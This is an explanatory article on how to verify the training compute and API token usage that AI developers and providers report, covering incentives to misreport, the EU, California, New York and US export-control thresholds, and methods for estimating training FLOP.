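# Verifying the Compute and API Usage That AI Developers Report

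## Who reports usage, and how a report can be wrong

Usage reporting in AI means telling another party how much computing it took to build or run an AI system, or how much a customer used a model. Governments rely on these figures to decide which developers fall under their rules for powerful models, and cloud companies and sellers of AI models use them to bill customers. The party that supplies the figures usually has a stake in them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that oversight of the most capable systems often rests on self-reporting by companies with growing incentives to obscure the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also says that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

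### Chips, training runs and tokens

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the simple, highly parallel arithmetic that AI needs, mostly multiplying and adding. Nvidia's H100 is one example. Several chips usually sit in one computer, called a node, and linked nodes make a cluster. A data center houses clusters and supplies their power, cooling and connections.

Developers put these chips to two main uses. In a training run a model learns from a large dataset, and for the biggest models thousands of chips work together on that one job for months. Inference is the use of the finished model: every question somebody puts to a chatbot sets off a little of it. (Between the two comes fine-tuning, where the developer refines a trained model on a smaller dataset. Whether that counts towards a training total depends on the rule.)

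Most customers have no direct access to the chips that run a model. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt, and the provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then generates its output one token at a time until it produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. The provider returns the response and a token count. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a fixed price per output token, under which the output charge rises in proportion to the number of tokens returned.

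The units are easy to confuse. Compute is the total number of calculations that the chips carried out, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Computing capacity is the rate at which the chips can carry out calculations, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, regardless of how many calculations it performed. Tokens measure the text in a model's input and output. A large model uses more operations per token than a small one, so converting a token count into compute requires knowing which model ran.

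Now take a data center with 12,000 H100 chips. Its operator declares one training run, on 10,000 of them, for 90 days.

That may be true, but the run may also have lasted longer, or the other 2,000 chips, which the declaration doesn't cover, may have been working on the same model. The operator might have rented the 10,000 chips to a customer the declaration doesn't name. Some of the chips might be in another country.

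### What each party can see

The developer builds the model on its own chips or on chips rented from a cloud provider, which gets them from a chip maker or a reseller. A model provider, often the developer itself, then sells customers access through an API, sometimes through a broker. The regulator is not a party to any of these transactions.

| Party | What it sees at first hand | What it has to take on trust |
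|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own code, data, settings and training logs | The condition of hardware it rents |
| Cloud provider | Which chips a customer rents and for how long, power draw, network traffic | Who ultimately owns the customer, what the job is for, what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Chip maker | Its own sales | Where the chips went after the sale, and who uses them remotely |
| Reseller or broker | The order it receives and the order it passes on | What happens at either end |
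| Model provider | Prompts, every generated token, which model ran | Who stands behind a reseller's account |
| API customer | Its own request, the response, the reported token count | Nearly everything else on the bill |
| Regulator | The reports that reach it | Their accuracy, unless the law lets it demand records or entry |

A cloud provider can see more of a training run than any other outsider. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed several providers to learn what they already record and how easily a customer could falsify it. Billing records, which show the hardware a customer requested and the hours it used, were the most reliable because a customer would find them very hard or impossible to alter. Names, addresses, card details and internet addresses are much less reliable because customers can fake many of them. Power use and traffic between machines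 fall in between, since a customer can reshape a job to disguise it but will probably lose performance. By design, providers mostly cannot see code, data or training settings. A provider can therefore report the number of chips and hours with some confidence, the customer's identity with less, and what the chips were doing with the least.

This assumes that the provider is independent of the developer. Google builds data centers for its own AI products, and Heim and colleagues also pointed to the close financial ties, as of 2024, between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They judged that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both sides profit from fast development. If the operator in the running example is also the developer, no second company has invoices that could contradict the declaration.

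API customers can see the least of how their usage is counted. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "hidden operations" for the steps a commercial service takes between prompt and answer, such as a model's intermediate reasoning. Users pay for these steps but can neither observe nor dispute them. The problem grows when an AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, buys through a broker. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace that chain in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*. The agent software generates the calls, the broker picks a provider for each one, the provider runs it and reports the tokens, and the user gets an answer with one aggregate bill. An error in that bill could have come from the agent software, the broker or the provider.

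### Who gains from a false figure

A developer near a legal threshold gains by underreporting, because crossing the threshold brings duties such as notifying the government. It could simply leave out chips or days. It could also describe one large run as several small ones, or split a model's training between two cloud providers so that neither sees a total large enough to report. Heim and colleagues compare this kind of splitting to "structuring" in banking, where a criminal breaks up a large payment to stay under the amount that a bank must report. They want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, so that a provider can spot a customer on pace to reach the threshold even if the customer leaves first.

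Other customers don't dispute the amount of usage but lie about who they are. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it says is meant to stop anyone from using data centers in third countries to get around existing export limits (BIS, 2026). Global News reported in *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* that overseas data centers serving companies in China, Russia and certain other countries now have to identify their end users. Chip suppliers must also ask whether a foreign data center's customers, or those customers' owners, are based in one of the restricted countries, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal or inability to answer counts as a warning sign.

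Shell companies and chains of resellers are obvious ways to hide from such questions. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) advises that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, presumably because of such resellers. A restricted company also has a reason to spread its use over several accounts that look unrelated, because the license requirement for serving restricted customers starts only above a set amount of computing power.

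A licensee also reports usage when it runs another firm's model on its own servers and owes that firm a fee for every token. The model's owner may see only the monthly statement, and the licensee saves money on every token left out of it. As with the developer, the reported figure errs on the low side, but here the underreporting harms a business partner that has a contract and perhaps a right to audit.

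Whoever bills for tokens gains by reporting too much. Du and colleagues give an example in which a user authorizes at most two calls to one model, one to draft a summary of a report and one to check it. The agent software can add a third call. The broker can send a call to a cheaper model and charge for the agreed one, and the provider can inflate the token count. In the worst variant, the broker replaces one genuine receipt with a copy of the other, so the bill contains no forged entry but charges for one call twice and omits the other. A checker that examines each receipt separately and then adds up the charges will find nothing wrong.

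*The More It Says, the More You Pay* considers a provider that counts tokens accurately but manipulates how the model generates text so that its answers are longer. The customer overpays, and a recount won't reveal it because the model did generate every token on the bill. Whether this counts as misreporting is debatable.

These accounts describe what a dishonest party could do, but they don't establish how often anyone does it. The incentive is clear, though, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from it. The paper proposes that providers give an auditor trusted by both sides information about how each answer was generated.

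### Mistakes and differing definitions

Many wrong figures are honest mistakes. For example, a log may count the lost hours twice when a job crashes and restarts, or someone may leave a cluster out of a spreadsheet.

Problems are harder to spot when two careful people count the same thing and get different numbers. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. One engineer may count that as one operation and another as two, so their totals differ by a factor of two. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result, and a definition of training compute can include or exclude those repeats. Heim and colleagues also distinguish a theoretical estimate of what a customer could have used, based on the hardware it had and for how long, from an empirical estimate of what it did use, based on measurements of the machines at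 work. If the 10,000 chips in the running example sat idle for a week while engineers repaired a network fault, the declared 90 days would be the correct length of time but would be misleading about how much work the chips did.

Counting tokens is no simpler. The billing scheme of Du and colleagues keeps five separate counts for each call: input the model newly processed, input for which it reused results saved in a cache, new cache entries, hidden reasoning, and output. Some of these can overlap, and only the pricing rule determines what the customer pays for the overlap. The user's policy also has to specify whether a call that the provider accepted but failed to complete is billable. Unless the customer and provider agree on such points in advance, the customer can find what look like extra tokens on a bill that is correct under the provider's rules.

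The direction of errors helps somewhat in telling deliberate misreporting from carelessness. Careless errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so suspicion is reasonable if a developer's errors always put its reported total just below the threshold, or a provider's always add to the bill. This is weak evidence in any single case. A reporting party that picks the most favorable definition each time will also produce this pattern without making a false entry, so it helps to fix the definition before asking for the number.

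### How much, by whom, where and for what

Verifying compute involves at least four questions: how much computing took place, who used it, where the chips were, and what the work was for. A report can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

The dispute over Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, shows this well. Singaporean authorities suspected that servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on to other destinations, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips that Megaspeed's local subsidiary had brought in. Nobody has proved the suspicion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and, as The Business Times reported in *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, said in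 December 2025 that on-site inspections had turned up no evidence of illicit transfers. (The Malaysian ministry, one of the bodies that Megaspeed cited, has since said that it never cleared the subsidiary.)

That argument is about where the chips are. But Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, as Global News noted. In that business, every chip can be where its owner said it would be, and an export-control official needs to know who is using it. Counting operations would not show where a chip is or who is using it.

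The purpose of the work is generally the hardest thing to establish from outside. A cloud provider can often tell large-scale training from inference by the pattern of activity, but Heim and colleagues found that it could not check finer points, such as which dataset was used to train a model, without looking at the customer's code or data.

The difference between checking what somebody declared and looking for what they left out matters for all four questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared uses of AI chips were as described and followed the rules, and ruling out undeclared uses, both in data centers that the verifier knows about and in ones that it doesn't. In the running example, a verifier could confirm everything declared about the 10,000 chips and still know nothing about the remaining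 2,000, or about a second building elsewhere.

Four tools can help check or limit usage. Metering measures use as it happens, through counters, logs or physical sensors, and gives a figure to compare with the declared one. Attestation is a statement about a device's identity or software, which the device signs with a key inside its hardware. It helps a verifier establish that a reading came from one of the 12,000 chips and not from another machine. In an audit, a person examines the records, and sometimes the building, to test whether the operator's invoices, logs and hardware match what it declared. A quota is a limit that the system enforces, so a client that has used up its entitlement gets no more, whatever it reports.

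## Finding out which rule applies and what it counts

Checking a usage figure starts with identifying the rule that requires it, because the rules in force count different things. The European Union, California and New York have set thresholds for the compute used to train a model. The newest US export rule sets one for the computing capacity that a data center makes available to certain customers. A developer approaches a training threshold gradually over weeks, but a data center can cross the capacity threshold in an afternoon by giving a customer access to a few more racks.

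### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, and heavier ones on the developers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in the second group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to Recital 111, this total includes everything the developer does before release to make the model more capable, such as pre-training (the first and usually the largest stage), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

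The example's declared run would almost certainly qualify. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Real runs fall well short of the peak, but this one would have to fall short by 87 percent to stay under the European threshold.

Under Article 52, the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the duty can arise before the training run ends. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model it wasn't notified of, or one below the threshold with comparable capabilities, so a developer that keeps its total to 9 × 10^24 could still have its model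 designated.

Two smaller thresholds come from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. It takes 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and it treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a developer in its own right if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. (The same guidelines cover how to estimate the total.)

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand any information it needs to judge compliance, including the technical documentation, which must state the training compute, training time and energy used. If that isn't enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model through an API or with access to the source code. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for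 incorrect or misleading answers alone.

The Commission has no express power to enter a data center and inspect the machines. It can ask for logs, but the developer produces them. Testing the model is a poor substitute, since two models of similar ability may have taken very different amounts of compute to train.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification the developer makes later. Most of the duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

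Those developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model above the threshold. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. None of these documents has to include a compute figure. The threshold only determines which developers must produce them, and each developer works out for itself whether a model is above it.

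The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the act includes no right to inspect chips or audit a total, and its ban on materially false statements concerns catastrophic risk and the developer's handling of it, so a false compute figure alone probably wouldn't violate the ban. The act does protect certain employees who report violations, and such a report may be the most likely way for anyone to learn that a developer has quietly passed 10^26.

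In the running example, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic determines whether the declared run could reach the California threshold of 10^26 operations. In 16-bit arithmetic it can't, and adding the other 2,000 chips for the same 90 days raises the ceiling only to 9.2 × 10^25. But an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the threshold counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. In 8-bit arithmetic the ceiling for the declared run is about 1.5 × 10^26, so determining whether the law applies requires a proper calculation.

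New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law uses the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and, as in California, developers do the counting themselves. The version that the legislature first passed also had a $100 million threshold for the cost of computing, which an auditor could have checked against cloud invoices. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so New York will have staff whose job is to follow these companies. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

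### Earlier US rules that no longer apply

For a while the US government required both kinds of figure. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. That is the peak of roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the data center in the running example would have been far too small to be reported. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposal.

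The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was much more ambitious. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared it to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. Close US partners could buy chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, such as India, Poland and Israel, had national caps on the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips they could import. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, needed no license. Operators could also apply for a certification that let them avoid licensing each site. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that operators with the broadest certification had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied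 and partner countries.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this scheme, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the country tiers and the control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists what survived: an exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment, and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips built into foreign products.

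### The US rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could rent time on them in a third country. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, in large part because data centers in those countries could supply the computing power to Chinese customers.

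The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the response. It took effect on November 19, 2026. As an interim final rule it binds companies at once, while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027. (Readers who look up the text will find "super intelligence" wherever they expect "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology.)

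The core provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The data center can be in any foreign country. The National Law Review article concludes that the text doesn't cover a Chinese company renting from an American site, because chips installed in the United States have not left the country.

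TPP comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Take the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations, and multiply by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 that is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. (In 8-bit arithmetic the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so unlike the FLOP thresholds this one doesn't move with the choice of precision.) Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. BIS gave no such conversion itself. The National Law Review article worked out approximate figures for several products:

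| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The data center in the running example holds about 190 million TPP, nearly sixteen times the threshold. If it stood in Malaysia, its operator could exceed the threshold by renting one chip in fifteen to a Chinese company. The 2,000 chips missing from its declaration alone total 31.7 million TPP.

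As worded, the threshold does not depend on how long the customer has the chips. A restricted customer who rents 758 H100s for a week exceeds it, as does one with a year's lease. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on those chips would take five months at their theoretical peak, and a good deal longer in practice.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let companies ship more than twice as much without a license. The comparison is loose because the old figure counted chips shipped to one buyer in a year, while the new one counts chips that restricted companies can use, regardless of when the data center bought them.

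### Which chips count together

Splitting a customer's chips between linked data centers doesn't avoid the license requirement, because the rule counts them together. Data centers are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two linked sites that each give a restricted customer 400 H100s provide 6.3 million TPP each, but their combined 12.7 million requires a license.

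If two unrelated restricted customers rent 500 H100s each, the rule doesn't settle whether the operator must add their compute together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. One operator could honestly report a total of 15.8 million TPP and apply for a license, while another with identical customers could honestly report two figures of 7.9 million and not apply.

The count can also change even if no chips move. Suppose a data center lawfully imports chips for local customers and a year later rents most of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own license, even if the current operator had no part in the original import. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage in the preamble that extends the requirement to customers elsewhere who train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. An operator that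 knows exactly how many chips each customer has can therefore still get the regulated figure wrong, because it doesn't know whom the customer is working for.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Most of the information the rule requires passes between companies and reaches the government only on request. A chip supplier must obtain details of the data center's know-your-customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data center refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A careful supplier will therefore not sell to a data center that does not answer.

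It works less well against a false answer. If a data center gives its supplier a customer list that includes a shell company, the supplier still has the paperwork that the rule requires. The supplier could still be liable, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, but somebody would have to show that there were warning signs.

The rule provides for regular reports to BIS only in a separate part. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license regardless of their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports them by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports contain: the parties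 and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can work out from this how much exempt capacity went to each country, but not how anyone uses it afterward. The exemption covers only this license requirement. WilmerHale notes that US-owned data centers get no exception from the 12-million-TPP control.

BIS can investigate further when it has a reason to. Exporters must keep their records for five years and produce them on demand, and inside the United States BIS can conduct inspections and issue subpoenas. Abroad, its officers visit buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be, but they need the host government's cooperation. That may be why the preamble's threats cover governments as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export-control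 system.

### Existing customers and the recommender exception

Data centers that already served restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stressed that the operator must have the license by then, not just a pending application. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define the term. A&O Shearman thought it reasonable to assume that anything over 12 million TPP qualifies. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), it is unclear what happens to an operator who applies promptly and hears nothing by February. The rule mentions only "future export restrictions".

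One notable exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software a shop or social network uses to choose what to show each user. The definition, as quoted by Holland & Knight, covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify. The supplier has to file a report with BIS that lists the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks it made.

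The preamble appears to contradict this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a passage under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days before they need a license. But according to the summary at the start of the same preamble, the license requirement does not apply to such systems at all. A regulation normally prevails over a conflicting preamble, which favors the exception. But an operator that wrongly relies on the exception is in breach, and Katten advises companies to confirm that it is available before depending on it.

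Even if the drafting were fixed, the exception would be hard to enforce. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the word "exclusively" makes the exception depend on how the chips are used rather than how many there are, and their use is hard for a cloud provider to establish.

### Doubts about the rule's legal footing

BIS also says that part of the new rule was already law. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license for chips sent abroad "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now says this phrase always covered data centers where such an entity was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. It urges anyone in violation to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as contestable.

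This older test measures a customer's share of the compute, while the new one measures an amount, so an operator has to apply both. In a data center with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese customer with 501 of them is well under 12 million TPP but has more than half of the chips. It is also uncertain whether "total compute" here means capacity or work done. A customer who keeps 40 percent of the chips busy while the rest sit idle has a minority of the capacity but does nearly all the work.

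More fundamentally, WilmerHale questioned whether Congress has given BIS the power to impose all of this. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to remote access through cloud services, but the bill has not become law. Companies have to comply for now, but the threshold in its present form may not survive a court challenge.

### Malaysia

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such a duty would be valuable for verification because it would pair a count of chips with a physical measurement that is harder to fake. But so far this is a second-hand account of an announcement, so it shouldn't be listed as a rule in force. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*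 (Tan, 2026) reported on November 24, 2026 that the government was preparing an advisory for data center operators after the US targeted entities in Malaysia. An advisory is a warning and doesn't necessarily require anyone to disclose anything.

### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the rescinded rules and the Malaysian announcement.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Who supplies the figure, and when | Power to check |
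|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative work | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | The developer, to the Commission, within two weeks | Yes: the Commission can demand records, evaluate the model and fine, but has no express right to enter a data center |
| California SB 53 | Cumulative work | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Nobody; the developer decides whether it is covered | Rests on self-report; the attorney general can sue |
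| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Cumulative work | As in California | Nobody; large developers register with the state | Rests largely on self-report; a state office follows the companies, and the attorney general can sue |
| US data center control (section 744.24) | Capacity | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted companies, about 758 H100s | The data center, to its chip supplier before a sale; the supplier, to BIS on request | Yes: BIS can demand the supplier's records, but visits abroad need the host government's cooperation |
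| US license rule for five countries | Capacity shipped | None; any covered chip | The exporter, to BIS, monthly for exempt shipments | Yes, with the same limits abroad |

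## Calculating training compute from records

To apply a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, someone must know how many operations a training run took. Developers rarely count them directly, and usually estimate the total from the chips they used and how long they used them, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed during training.

### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

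Training compute = number of chips × active seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. They fall short of the peak because they wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for language models as 20 to 60 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs.

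The declared run in the running example used 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 40 percent, the estimate is:

10,000 × (7.78 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

An auditor can get the number of chips and the hours from invoices, and the chips' peak performance from the manufacturer. Utilization is much harder to find. When Epoch AI analyzed the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models. If the developer in the running example refused to disclose its utilization, the range of 20 to 60 percent would put the run between 1.5 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so the auditor could still tell which threshold the run had crossed.

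The assumed utilization can matter for other models. In the guidelines mentioned above, the European Commission (2025) estimated an image generator's training compute from its developer's 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. Assuming 50 percent utilization, it arrived at about 10^23 FLOP, the level it treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. At 40 percent, the estimate is 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below that level.

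The active time and the utilization also have to refer to the same period. If a network fault idled the chips for one week of a 90-day run, the developer can count 83 days at 40 percent utilization or all 90 days at an average of 37 percent. Using 83 days and 37 percent would subtract the lost week twice. When the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

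The peak used in the calculation has to match the number format. An H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. At 40 percent utilization, an 8-bit version of the declared run would take 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To pass the Californian threshold, it would need 65 percent utilization, which is above the usual range. Many runs mix formats, and if a chip handles several jobs in different formats at once, its utilization reading doesn't separate them. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format, which tends to overestimate the compute.

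### Converting capacity into work

The same formula converts the US export-control threshold, which is a measure of capacity, into operations. Dividing the 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives a peak rate of 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, a customer with that much capacity could perform this much work in a year:

(7.5 × 10^17) × (3.15 × 10^7) × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

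That is just short of the European threshold. The total would exceed it with a utilization of 43 percent, or with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the total to 1.9 × 10^25 operations without changing the TPP. All 12,000 chips in the running example could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, so they could pass the Californian threshold in roughly eight months.

These figures assume that the chips work on one model all year. An export official who knows a customer's TPP therefore knows roughly how much work the customer could do, but not how much it did. Calculating capacity from work requires knowing the duration, because 2,500 chips can do the same work in 360 days as 10,000 chips in 90.

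### Estimating from the model

The other estimate requires no information about the chips:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

It applies to dense transformers. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all of its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for every token.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter each time the model processes a token in training. The forward pass, where the model makes a prediction, takes two operations per parameter. The chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error in the prediction, takes four. The chip uses one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the error depends on the parameter, and another multiplication and addition to calculate how it depends on the input. It then uses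 the second result to work out the correction for the preceding layer of the model.

Suppose the model in the running example has 400 billion parameters and processed 12.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.28 × 10^13), or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the hardware-based estimate.

The token count has to include repeats. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply the number of training examples by the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. A calculation based only on the size of the data set would give less than 1 percent of the true compute.

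The formula also needs adjusting for sparse models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the subnetworks, so the calculation should include only the parameters active for that token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training took 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold. An auditor who knew only the advertised size would overestimate the compute tenfold.

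Long texts cause the opposite error, making the simple formula's result too low. A transformer compares each token with others in the text, a step called attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with one that includes attention. The difference is small because Meta mostly used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5 percent of the training. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the formula that includes attention.

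The Commission's test for when the simple formula is safe looks like a mistake. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the number of parameters should be much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, that means about 11,000 parameters, so every modern language model passes. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, uses a much stricter test that compares the length of the input with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token).

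The simple formula can be badly wrong for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training material. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

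For a language model, the imbalance is usually smaller. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion tokens of attempted answers and then trained on 1 trillion of them, the generation would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the training 2.4 × 10^24. Chips also tend to run at much lower utilization when they generate text one token at a time, so applying the main run's 40 percent utilization to these chip-hours would overestimate the FLOP.

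### Comparing the two estimates

Agreement between the two estimates is good evidence only if they are independent, and often they aren't. A developer can measure utilization by timing how many tokens the model processes per second, multiplying by six times the number of parameters, and dividing by the chips' combined peak. In the running example, the model processed about 1.65 million tokens per second, which gives a utilization of 40 percent. A hardware estimate that uses this figure must match the model estimate, because it is the same calculation rearranged.

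An auditor learns more by taking the chip-hours from a cloud provider's invoice and calculating the utilization that the declared total implies. The declared 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies 40 percent, which is ordinary. If the developer had declared 10^25 FLOP for the same chips and days, the implied utilization would be 13 percent, and the auditor should ask why the developer paid for so many chips and got so little computation from them.

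Honest estimates can also differ. Erben and colleagues found that the two calculations differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to do both. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) to determine whether a model is over the threshold. But in the annex of the same study, they recommend the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower whenever the estimates differ. If the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the European threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

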